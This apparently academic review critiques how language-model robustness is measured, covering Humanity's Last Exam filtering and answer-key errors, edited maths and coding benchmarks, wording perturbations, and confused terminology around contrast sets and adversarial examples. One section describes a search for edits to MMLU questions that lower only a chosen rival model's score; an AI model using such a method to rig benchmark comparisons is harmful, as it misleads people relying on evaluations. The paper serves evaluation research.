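The best-known recent benchmark of this kind is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, mostly in academic subjects. Its creators report that models had passed 90% on earlier tests of academic knowledge. They ran each proposed question on leading language models before submission and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers gave feedback on the remaining questions, organisers and experts approved them, and a public review followed the release.

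Phan and colleagues interpret the low scores at launch as evidence of a large gap between models and human experts. The gap may well have been real, but filtering guaranteed low scores for the models used to do it and made them likely for similar models. Filtering affects later models less directly, so a rise in scores between generations can reflect both better ability and a weaker filtering effect. *ReThinker* (2026) reports scores below 10% for GPT-4 and Claude 3 and about 25.4% for xAI's Grok 4, all since replaced by newer models.

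The filter also complicates the finding by Phan and colleagues that every model had a calibration error above 70%, meaning that the models' stated confidence was far above the share of questions they got right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on a set of questions and gets 80% of them right. If a filter keeps only the other 20%, the model is 80% confident and 0% correct on the questions that remain. Selection alone can therefore make a well-calibrated model look badly overconfident. As a result, this test can't show whether the models used in the filter, or models similar to them, are well calibrated.

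Wrong answers in the key are another problem, as expected from the label arithmetic. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier audits that found ambiguous questions and incorrect answers, and reports a check of the whole benchmark. Outside experts judged each question, answer and reference solution, several leading models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for faulty questions that seemed fixable.

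| Result of the check | Questions |
|---|---|
| Sound as released | 668 |
| Repaired and checked again | 1,143 |
| Still uncertain | 689 |

A repair could be to the question, the reference solution or the answer, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. The uncertain group includes questions that experts disagreed on or that needed knowledge the team didn't have.

Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If the whole gain came from those questions, the faulty questions would make up roughly a quarter of the benchmark. A gain of 7 to 10 points is large for a test on which Grok 4 scored about 25%. The faulty questions also make it hard to accept the average of over 90% that *ReThinker* gives for human experts, since an expert who answered a faulty question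 correctly would often disagree with the key.

The audit probably overstates the gain somewhat. The evidence included the models' own attempts, so the audit was more likely to catch a wrong answer in the key when the models had answered differently than when they had given the same wrong answer. Correcting the first kind of error raises the models' scores, and correcting the second would lower them. Zhai and colleagues also work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, although human experts made the final decisions under their protocol.

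## Edited coding and mathematics problems for large language models

Humanity's Last Exam collected new questions that language models had failed. Researchers have also edited problems from older public benchmarks that models often solve. As before, some edits change the correct answer, some are meant to keep it, and some come from a search for changes that make one model fail. The resulting drops in accuracy are harder to interpret than those of earlier classifiers, because the original problem may have been in a model's training data and many of the answers are open-ended.

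### Changed numbers and changed logic

The table shows four small edits to this school problem: "Ana buys 4 pens at $3 each and a $5 pad. How much does she spend?" The answer to the original is 4 × 3 + 5 = 17.

| Edit | Example | New answer | Does the method still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Ana" becomes "Priya" | 17 | Yes |
| Number format | "$3" becomes "3 dollars" | 17 | Yes |
| Number | "4 pens" becomes "6 pens" | 23 | Yes |
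| Logic | "$3 each" becomes "$3 in total" | 8 | No |

A model that had memorised the answer 17 would pass the name and format edits and fail the other two. One that had memorised the method (multiply the pens by the price, then add the pad) would fail only the logic edit, where it would still answer 17. Changing the numbers would never reveal that this second model is over-invariant.

In a templated benchmark, blanks replace the names and numbers in each problem, and a program fills the blanks and computes the new answer. GSM-Symbolic does this for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and Functional-MATH does it for MATH, a set of American high-school competition problems. A template can generate many new problems, but the same method solves them all. When a template varies names and numbers together, any drop in accuracy also combines the effects of edits that keep the answer and edits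 that change it.

### Simple and hard edits to competition problems

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested changes of logic directly. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard variation of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The original method still works on the simple variation but fails on the hard one. Both edits change the answer, and the students kept them as small as they could. A search based on similarity of meaning found the original problem from its hard variation almost as reliably as from its simple one.

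In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sat in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible trios and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but the person in the middle must also present second, which happens in a third of cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as "all three sit together" and gave the original answer of 1/12.

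Huang and colleagues tested 18 models without letting them run code, because a short search program solves many of the problems. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models.

| Model | Original | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
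| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The headline drop of 16.49 points for o1-mini is the gap between its simple and hard scores. Its drop from the original problems to the hard ones is 15.8 points, and across all 18 models that drop ranges from about 5 to 32 points. The original and hard scores imply that o1-mini's contrast consistency, the share of problems it solved in both versions, is between 72.8% and 78.5%.

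The hard edits resemble a contrast set, because people made small changes that alter the answer without tailoring them to a model. But Gardner and colleagues wanted contrast sets to add no new challenges, and these edits do. The instructions were to write versions that need "harder problem-solving skills", for instance by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large for brute force. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) likewise notes that the hard edits make problems more complex to solve. A model could therefore read every edited word correctly and still lose points, so the drop in score alone doesn't show how many of its errors come from still using the old method.

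Huang and colleagues looked for memorisation by reading 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted an error as memorisation if the model ignored a changed assumption or applied the old technique without checking that it fitted. About 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's met this description, but these shares are rough because they represent only about eight and five answers.

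Showing models the original problem with its solution before asking the edited one helped nearly every model on the simple edits. On the hard edits, it corrected 24% to 40% of the large commercial models' errors, but it also caused new errors on problems they had previously solved, equal to 18% to 40% of the original number of errors. The net gain was below five points for most models.

### Memorised problems as a cause of drops

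Benchmark problems are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. A model that recalls an answer scores a point without solving the problem, and it can lose that point after even a trivial edit. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 20% of a test and can solve 70% of problems it hasn't seen. It scores 20 + 0.8 × 70 = 76% on the original test and 70% on fresh versions of equal difficulty. The six-point drop comes entirely from the inflated original score, and the model may have reasoned equally well about both versions.

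Memorisation can make a model's accuracy drop after either kind of edit. The model may repeat the old answer after an edit that changes it, or fail to recall the answer after an edit that keeps it. Neither drop would be much evidence of how the model handles problems it has never seen.

The MATH benchmark is split into training problems and test problems. MetaMath-13B scored 32.3% on the original training problems but only 5.2% on the original test problems. After simple edits, it scored 7.3% on the training problems and 7.8% on the test problems. Its advantage on the training problems disappeared, which is strong evidence that it had learned particular problems.

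The same comparison gives no sign of memorisation for o1-mini, which scored 93.9% on training originals and 94.8% on test originals. Its drop on hard edits was also similar, at 14.6 points in the training part and 17.4 in the test part. It could still have memorised some problems, since the test part is public too. But memorised answers are unlikely to explain its whole drop, because it did just as well on the simple edits as on the originals, and the simple edits also change the answer.

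Earlier work on Functional-MATH found relative drops of 58% to 80% when the numbers in problems were changed. Huang and colleagues did not see drops that large in the newer models they tested, and they interpret this as progress in handling simple edits.

### One-word flips in programming problems

Over-invariance seems easy to test for in programs, because we can run them. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, a small preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises with automatic tests. They had Claude Sonnet 4 change one word at a time, such as "max" to "min", for up to ten steps. Six models then wrote programs for the altered problems. When the original function name was kept, 46% of the programs still passed the original tests.

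Ismailov and Asanova count the 54% as adaptation to the new task. But they ran every program on the original tests, so a failure shows only that the program doesn't solve the old problem. If an edit changes "find the maximum sum" to "find the minimum sum", a program that returns the minimum fails the old tests, and so does one that crashes. Between 8% and 15% of the problems went unsolved before any edit, so some of the 54% are probably ordinary failures.

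A pass is also ambiguous, because a correct program for the new problem will pass the old tests if the flipped word affects nothing they cover. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge both weaknesses, which could be fixed by writing new tests for each altered problem.

The summary also describes the 54% as the response to a single flip, but the edits accumulated. By the tenth step, fewer than 30% of most models' programs passed the old tests, so the share that departed from the old solution after one flip was probably lower than 54%.

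Their deletion experiment is better evidence about memorisation. They removed 10% of the remaining words at each step, and the models still passed the original tests about 85% of the time when the function name was intact. According to the summary, 90% of the prompt was gone by the end, but ten such steps would leave about 35%. Replacing the function name with a neutral word lowered the pass rates by roughly 10 to 21 points. The models seem to have recognised a familiar exercise from its name and supplied the usual solution, so they can also easily miss a changed word.

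### Typos, padding and rewording that should keep the answer

Tests of over-sensitivity instead need edits meant to leave the answer unchanged. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies such edits to the wording and layout of questions from eight common benchmarks. The edits fall into four groups: changes to words, such as typos and split words; padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks; added text, such as a persona; and paraphrases by GPT-4o. The added text works much like the irrelevant sentences in earlier tests.

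The table shows the average loss, in percentage points, on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures overstate the effect of a typical edit. For each benchmark, Romanou and colleagues took the most damaging edit in each group, so the losses are worst cases, as in AddSent. The typo setting also alters each word with 50% probability, which is not a slight change, though a person could usually still read the question.

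Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are the newest systems in the table, and stronger ones have come out since. GPT-5 ran with almost no time to reason, so its losses may shrink at higher reasoning settings. Reasoning before answering helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little, reducing its average loss on three of the most damaging word changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Average accuracy can hide many changed answers, because an edit may break some questions and repair others. Romanou and colleagues therefore measure how consistently a model answers the versions of each question. If p is the share of a question's versions that the model gets right, then

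total variance in correctness = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p).

Suppose one model gets every version right for 80% of questions and every version wrong for the rest, while another gets four out of five versions right for every question. Both average 80% and have a total variance of 0.16, but this variance comes entirely from differences between questions for the first model and entirely from wording for the second. The wording term made up about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Each model answered each version only once, so this term also includes any randomness in the model's answers.

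Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, studied changes in vocabulary and grammar separately. They had Llama 3.3 70B replace words with synonyms in one version and restructure sentences in another, for instance from active to passive. They tested 23 models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), a sample of SQuAD, and AMEGA (open-ended questions about medical cases).

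| Benchmark | Average loss, synonyms | Average loss, grammar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD, F1 | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA, score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Some of the loss on MMLU may come from damaged questions. In one published example, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs", the standard name for Abraham Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities". Someone who knows the theory would probably work it out, but the question now also tests whether they can recognize a paraphrased technical term. On SQuAD, where the instructions ruled out changing the words of the answer, the loss from synonyms was much smaller.

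Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, and Kostić and colleagues conclude that size can reduce robustness. But the same pattern would appear if the synonyms had spoiled some of the questions. Suppose they made 17% of the questions unanswerable, and every model guessed among the four options. A model with 80% accuracy would lose 0.17 × (80 − 25), or about 9.4 points, and one with 38.8% would lose about 2.3. GPT-5-mini, at 80.0%, actually lost 9.3 points, and Gemma 3 1B, at 38.8%, lost 2.7. A weak model has fewer correct answers to lose, so a bigger drop doesn't necessarily mean a more fragile model. The match doesn't prove that 17% of the questions were spoiled, because the models could instead all be equally over-sensitive to the synonyms.

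The two studies also seem to disagree about rankings. In *Brittlebench*, a single kind of edit changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases. Kostić and colleagues found that synonym changes hardly affected the order of 23 models on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The correlations were lower on SQuAD and AMEGA, between 0.87 and 0.93. Part of the difference between the studies is that one swap between neighbouring models counts as a changed order in *Brittlebench* but barely lowers a rank correlation.

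### New names and number formats in school problems

Changing a name or writing "5 dollars" instead of "$5" does not change the meaning of a math word problem. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made 677 pairs of original and edited problems from GSM8K, 341 with new names and 336 with new number formats. They counted a flip when a model solved the original but failed the edited version.

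| Model | New names | New number formats | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

A flip rate isn't the same as the drop in accuracy, because it leaves out problems that the model failed at first and solved after the edit. For Mistral-7B on number formats, at most 36.9% of the pairs could have changed from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by at least 26 points. That is a surprisingly large effect for writing "$5" as "5 dollars", and the result needs replication before anyone relies on it. All three models are also small by current standards.

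Han and colleagues then examined 60 flips in each model. They reran the edited problem and, at one layer of the network, copied in the internal values from the original problem wherever the two texts differed. This restored the right answer in 43 of the 60 cases for Llama-3-8B, three for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. The same over-sensitivity can therefore have a local cause in one model and a more spread-out cause in another.

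### Checking that the answer survived

Romanou and colleagues checked the four kinds of word change most likely to alter an answer. GPT-5 judged 2,400 altered questions and found five that had lost information needed for the original answer. On a smaller sample, its judgements agreed with those of three human experts 94% of the time. The failures involved phrases such as "greater than", where splitting or deleting a word can damage the logic.

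*perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes an IBM tool for making such edits, reports a much lower rate. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether edited texts kept their meaning. Edits designed to preserve it averaged 0.67, while edits that deliberately changed the content scored 0.15. The rate is lower than 99.8% partly because the judge was asked a stricter question, since adding a persona to a prompt changes its message but may not change the right answer. The 0.67 average also includes a few kinds of edit that the judge saw only once or twice.

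Automatic judges also make the opposite mistake, passing edits that change the correct answer. In one pair that the judge passed, "What is the capital of France" becomes a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". As with synonym attacks, a test that relied on the judge would penalise a model for correctly changing its answer.

Tran also gives an example of instability that average accuracy hides. Swapping easily confused words left each model's score almost unchanged but changed around fifty of its answers.

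### Edits that lower one model's score

Someone could rig a comparison between models by finding edits to the test questions that hurt only a rival model. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) searched for such edits to 285 MMLU questions, using Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran existing attacks that swap words or characters, guided by the target model's probabilities for the four options. They then added a rule that an edit should make the target answer incorrectly while the other two models still answer correctly.

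With Mistral-7B as the target and word swaps as the attack, the results were as follows.

| Model | Before | Ordinary attack | With the added rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (target) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The rule barely changed the damage to Mistral-7B, but it removed the damage to the others. In another run, Qwen2-7B fell from 0.74 to 0.58, below the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, which rose from 0.58 to 0.62. Some other reported results use only a chemistry subset, so they aren't comparable with the scores before the attack.

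The added rule partly checks the gold label, because if two other models still choose the original answer, the edit probably hasn't changed the correct answer. But the rule makes the scores useless for comparing models' ability, as with adversarially collected data, and here the distortion is deliberate.

Some of the drop in accuracy may not reflect a lack of knowledge. The attacks could alter the instructions as well as the question, and one successful pattern replaced "Answer:" with "note". Each model had to give its answer letter in a single token, a short piece of text, so a model that began with another word would be marked wrong even if it could otherwise have answered correctly.

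### Where the boundary is when answers are open-ended

The idea of a decision boundary carries over from classifiers to multiple-choice questions, since each input gets one of four labels. The answer to a mathematics problem, however, can be any number. We can still treat each answer as a label, but problems with the same label no longer group together in large regions. For example, if the answer is 17 when Ana buys 4 pens, 20 when she buys 5 and 23 when she buys 6, almost every small change to the numbers crosses the true boundary.

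Huang and colleagues counted how often a wrong answer to an edited problem exactly matched the original problem's answer. Such answers made up less than 10% of the errors for all but three of the 18 models. Most errors on the hard edits were therefore new wrong answers, which are not over-invariance in the strict sense, even when the model had carried over part of an old method.

A model can also solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the edited round-table problem 20 times, and it answered correctly half the time. A single attempt would have placed the problem on either side of the decision boundary at random. Reporting how often the model is right over repeated attempts would describe its performance on each problem better than a single label.

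Many different programs can correctly solve the same coding problem, so tests determine whether an answer is correct. Once the problem is edited, the old tests check for the wrong behavior. AMEGA's questions have no single correct answer, and a language model scores each response against a list of medical criteria. Editing one of these questions can therefore lower the score by degrees, without the response changing from right to wrong.

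## How papers have confused the three kinds of test

A model should change its answer when an edit changes the correct answer and keep its answer when the edit doesn't, but papers often report results on both kinds of edit under one name. Some of the resulting confusion is only about words, but the rest has led to claims that the data do not support, including claims about what language models cannot do.

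### One robustness score for opposite edits

Papers more often average label-changing and label-keeping edits into one score than state outright that a drop on a contrast set shows poor adversarial robustness, a claim that seems rare.

For *GSM-Plus*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write eight variations of each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and people then revised about 19% of the variations. They call the dataset adversarial, although nobody searched for edits that would make a particular model fail. Five of the eight variations normally change the answer: three alter the numbers, one adds a calculation, and one turns a stated fact into the question. Two keep the answer the same, one by rewording the question and the other by adding an irrelevant sentence. The last deletes a fact needed to answer the question, so the model should point out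 that something is missing.

They measure robustness as the relative fall in accuracy from the original questions to all the variations together. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.25% to 85.58%, a relative drop of 8.23%. People scored slightly higher on the variations than on the originals, so the edits don't seem to have made the questions harder for them.

The single figure doesn't distinguish over-sensitivity from over-invariance. Suppose two models solve every original question and get six of the eight variations right, so both have a drop of 25%. One is over-sensitive and fails whenever a question is reworded or gains an irrelevant sentence. The other is over-invariant and repeats the old answer whenever a question gains a calculation or is turned around.

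Li and colleagues also break their results down by type of edit. The models did worst on missing facts, changed calculations and irrelevant sentences, which include both edits that change the answer and edits that keep it. The data therefore support a conclusion about each kind of edit, but not about robustness in general. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which builds on this dataset, does note that many of its edits change the computation and need new answers.

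The 2021 survey of language research by Wang and colleagues puts both label-keeping and label-changing edits in a section on robustness against adversarial attacks. Its definition of robust accuracy includes accuracy on a contrast set, whereas in image research the term covers only changes that keep the gold label. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, because the survey states the correct response to each kind of edit and calls the two lines of research complementary. But its table of robustness benchmarks lists label-changing edits, distractor passages and Adversarial NLI together, without showing that they test different things.

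Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) groups Jia and Liang's distractor passages under "Adversarial Benchmarks" with questions from Dynabench, which people wrote to fool a model. It plots scores on these tests against scores on ordinary ones, with a diagonal line for equal performance. The distractor passages come with the same questions as the ordinary test, so a point below the line would mean that the added sentences hurt the model. For Dynabench, it could just mean that the questions are harder, so the distances from the line aren't comparable between the two tests.

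### The same name for opposite edits

Two small studies tested ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI and on what each called a contrast set. *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (2025) used a program to alter hypotheses so that the label changed, and accuracy fell from 89.8% to 74.9%. Sanwal (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets*, replaced words with synonyms so that the label would stay the same, and accuracy fell from 89.9% to 72.5%. The 2025 study tested whether the model changes its prediction when the label changes, while Sanwal tested whether it keeps its prediction when the label stays the same, so the similar drops are not a replication.

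Sanwal then concludes that models show "excessive stability to changes that significantly alter text meaning". That is over-invariance, which a test made of synonym swaps can't detect. If the labels are right, the model's fault was changing its answer when the meaning stayed the same. The conclusion should be that ELECTRA-small is over-sensitive to synonyms.

Even in that version, some of the labels are doubtful. In one example, a woman is painting stars on a picture of a flag, and the hypothesis "The woman is sewing" becomes "The woman is a tailor". Sanwal counts the model's switch from "contradiction" to "neutral" as an error, but a tailor can paint, so the model is right. In another, "talks on a cellphone" becomes "babbles on a cellphone", and "neutral" is again a defensible answer. Sanwal checked the altered sentences for grammar and coherence, but doesn't report having people relabel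 them.

Other researchers have kept the tests apart. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (2020), which describes the program used in the 2025 study, discusses contrast sets separately from adversarial datasets and warns that adversarial datasets may be biased by the specific models used to build them. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) tests models on adversarial examples "which do not flip the label" and leaves label-changing edits out of its test sets, since training on such edits would inflate the scores. *CLINE* (2021) tests ordinary and adversarially trained versions of BERT and RoBERTa separately on TextFooler's examples and on contrast sets, which can show whether a model has improved on one and worsened on the other.

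### An attack success rate with nothing to attack

An attack success rate covers only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. The documentation for TextAttack, a software library for attacking language models, gives an example in *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* A model misclassified 43 of 200 film reviews before any attack. The attack ran on the other 157 and succeeded on 128, a success rate of 81.5%. The model's error rate after the attack was higher, at 85.5%, because it also includes the 43 reviews that the model had already misclassified.

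*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines an adversarial input as an original input plus an imperceptible change of limited size, then reports an attack success rate of 55.3% for ChatGPT on the third round of Adversarial NLI. But workers wrote those hypotheses from scratch, so there were no originals to change. The figure must be ChatGPT's error rate, 664 wrong out of 1,200. It would be more accurate to say that ChatGPT got 44.7% right, against 33.3% for guessing, on examples that people had kept because they fooled RoBERTa.

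The same study's results on Adversarial GLUE also appear to be error rates. Its 39.9% on sentiment, for example, matches 59 errors on all 148 sentences. The study finds that most models barely beat guessing and concludes that their adversarial robustness is "not promising", but the models had no training examples for these tasks, so they may have done almost as badly on unaltered sentences.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) avoids this problem by also reporting GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's accuracy on the corresponding unaltered examples. Its scores still measure how well attacks transfer from other models, because the attacks in Adversarial GLUE were generated against models like BERT. An attack aimed at GPT-4 itself might lower its accuracy further, so the "robust accuracy" the paper reports is only an upper bound.

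Adversarial GLUE mixes altered examples with examples that have no unaltered version. Its creators, Wang and colleagues, thank Robin Jia and Yixin Nie for letting them incorporate their datasets, and Nie led the work on Adversarial NLI. An average over the whole benchmark therefore combines both kinds of example.

### Selected errors cited as a measure of ability

A model can score zero on examples chosen because it got them wrong, however able it is. Bowman sampled papers that cite Adversarial NLI and easily found some that leave out how workers collected it. He gives four examples, all from 2020 and 2021:

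- Talmor and colleagues cite it as showing that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". The data show that workers could find sentences with negation that models got wrong. To learn how often models mishandle negation, we would need sentences chosen without regard to the models' answers.
- Hidey and colleagues cite it as showing that numerical reasoning and inferences from word meanings are difficult. The results support a narrower claim, that these were among the ways in which workers managed to fool the models.
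- Bender and colleagues describe adversarial filtering as careful manipulation that removes "spurious cues", and use the resulting scores to argue that "no actual language understanding is taking place". But the filter removes whatever simple classifiers get right, and they can be right because an example is easy. The scores show that models do worse once the easiest examples are gone.
- Liu and colleagues use the target models' own scores to say that models like BERT "may still suffer catastrophic failures in adversarial scenarios". Bowman calls this trivial but easy to misread, since it would be true of any model that makes mistakes.

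Bowman doesn't count how many of the citing papers make such claims, so his sample shows that the mistake occurs in prominent work but not how common it is.

He also found old results cited as if they described current systems. An award-winning 2020 paper by Linzen cites Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". Later systems, pre-trained on large amounts of text, did much better on the same test. The experiment supports a claim about the sixteen systems it tested, as long as the claim gives the date.

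Part of the cause is that analysis takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference, all about pre-trained models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. A reader who compares the successes of the newest models with the published failures of older ones will underestimate the newest models. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%.

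These are substantive errors, and Bowman argues that they have practical consequences. People who run a system and can see that it works have little reason to believe researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore those researchers' accurate warnings about harm.

### Whose decision boundary a contrast set samples

Gardner and colleagues write in their abstract that contrast sets provide "a local view of a model's decision boundary", but they say in a footnote to their definition that they mean the true boundary, not a model's.

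The footnote fits the definition. A contrast set consists of inputs and their gold labels, so experts could write one before any model existed. If a model gives the pivot and the edit the same label but people give them different ones, the model's boundary doesn't separate the two. The boundary could be one word away in another direction, or far from both texts. Finding it takes a search against the model, as in *DeepFool*.

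The sentence in the abstract could say that contrast sets sample the true boundary near a test example and show whether a model agrees with it at those points. The slip does little harm within the paper, which later correctly compares the true boundary with the model's. It is more likely to mislead readers who work on explaining models, because that field usually uses "the decision boundary" to mean the model's.

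### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed a model's decision. For example, a bank's model would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned more. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) defines a counterfactual explanation as the closest input x′ to x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x), sometimes with the condition that x′ comes from the training data. This definition doesn't depend on the gold label O(x′). In research on datasets, however, a counterfactual edit is one that changes the gold label, as most contrast edits do.

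The model that labels any review containing "love" positive wrongly labels "I wanted to love this movie" positive. Changing "love" to "like" makes the model's label negative, so the new sentence is a counterfactual explanation and correctly reveals the rule. But people call both sentences negative, so it isn't a counterfactual edit in the dataset sense. Adding "and I did" to the original changes the gold label to positive. The model labels both versions positive, so this is a contrast edit but not a counterfactual explanation.

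Counterfactual explanations are closer to adversarial perturbations than to contrast edits. Poché and colleagues write that counterfactual explanations and adversarial perturbations "only differ in the goal", since the former explain a decision and the latter usually test robustness. They add that an adversarial perturbation can count as a counterfactual.

Published cases of counterfactual explanations being mistaken for contrast sets are harder to find than cases of the other confusions, but the effect would be serious. If someone collected counterfactual explanations for a model and treated the model's new labels as correct, the model would score 100% whatever its ability. The risk grows when programs write the texts. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* uses generated counterfactuals as contrast sets and finds that models often score higher on those written by GPT-4o than on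 the original test, which it suggests may mean that these sets are too easy. People need to confirm that the gold label has changed before researchers use such texts as contrast sets.

### When a changed answer is the error

Han and colleagues' flip rates count how often a model's answer goes from right to wrong after an edit that keeps the correct answer the same, so a low rate is good. When contrast edits change the correct answer, a model that never changes its answer is wrong on every edited version of an example it first got right. Readers can't interpret a flip rate unless the author says which kind of edit produced it.

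The term "attack success rate" has the same ambiguity. Chen and colleagues use it for synonym attacks, which succeed when the model's answer changes, and for antonym attacks, which succeed when it doesn't. RoBERTa's rate for antonym attacks rose after training on synonyms, which means it had become less responsive to antonyms. A reader who took the figure as a rate of changed answers would conclude the opposite.

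Chen and colleagues define both measures clearly, and they introduced the names "fickle" and "obstinate" for the two kinds of adversarial example because the existing names caused confusion. But they write in their introduction that synonym attacks target a model's "weakness of being invariant to certain types of changes", which describes antonym attacks. Synonym attacks exploit predictions that respond too much to small changes.

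A clearer report would give the share of label-keeping edits that changed the model's answer and the share of label-changing edits that didn't. With three or more labels, it would also need to give the model's accuracy, because a model can change its answer after a label-changing edit and still choose the wrong label.

### The case for a broad definition of "adversarial example"

Gardner and colleagues don't count contrast edits as adversarial examples, because they define adversarial examples as keeping the gold label. Chen and colleagues define the term more broadly, as any input crafted to confuse a model. Their attacker succeeds whenever the model's answer f(x′) differs from the correct answer O(x′), so an edit that changes the gold label but not the model's answer counts as a success. TextAttack's documentation also includes inputs designed from scratch to fool a model, and uses "adversarial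 perturbation" only for changes to existing inputs. By that definition, the examples that workers wrote for Adversarial NLI would also be adversarial examples.

Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2018), in *Structure-Preserving Transformation*, argue that adversarial examples don't need to be made by small changes. An attacker doesn't know a new image's gold label until people have labelled it, and staying close to a labelled image is a convenient way to guess that label. Their method changes the brightness levels across a whole picture, so a handwritten 7 may have a grey background but still look like a 7. It lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy on MNIST from 88.79% to 9.79%. Although these images lie outside the radius that the network was trained on, its answers are still wrong. This is a good argument against requiring small changes, but it doesn't directly support including label-changing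 edits, because the pictures keep their original labels.

The broad definition makes sense because someone trying to exploit a model benefits from any wrong answer. It also removes Gardner and colleagues' reason for excluding contrast edits, but they give another reason elsewhere, that contrast sets are "not intentionally adversarial". The experts who made the edits were trying to map the true boundary, not to make a model fail. If a model keeps its old answer on one of these edits, it makes the same kind of error that an antonym attack finds, and only the way of finding it differs. Whether to call the edit adversarial is a question of wording, as long as the author says how it was found.

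A claim established under one definition of adversarial examples may not hold under the other. Chen and colleagues describe adversarial training as the most effective defence yet found against adversarial examples. In their tests on MultiNLI, it made synonym attacks less successful, which fits the claim under the narrow definition. But antonym attacks, which also produce adversarial examples under the broad definition, succeeded about as often as before.
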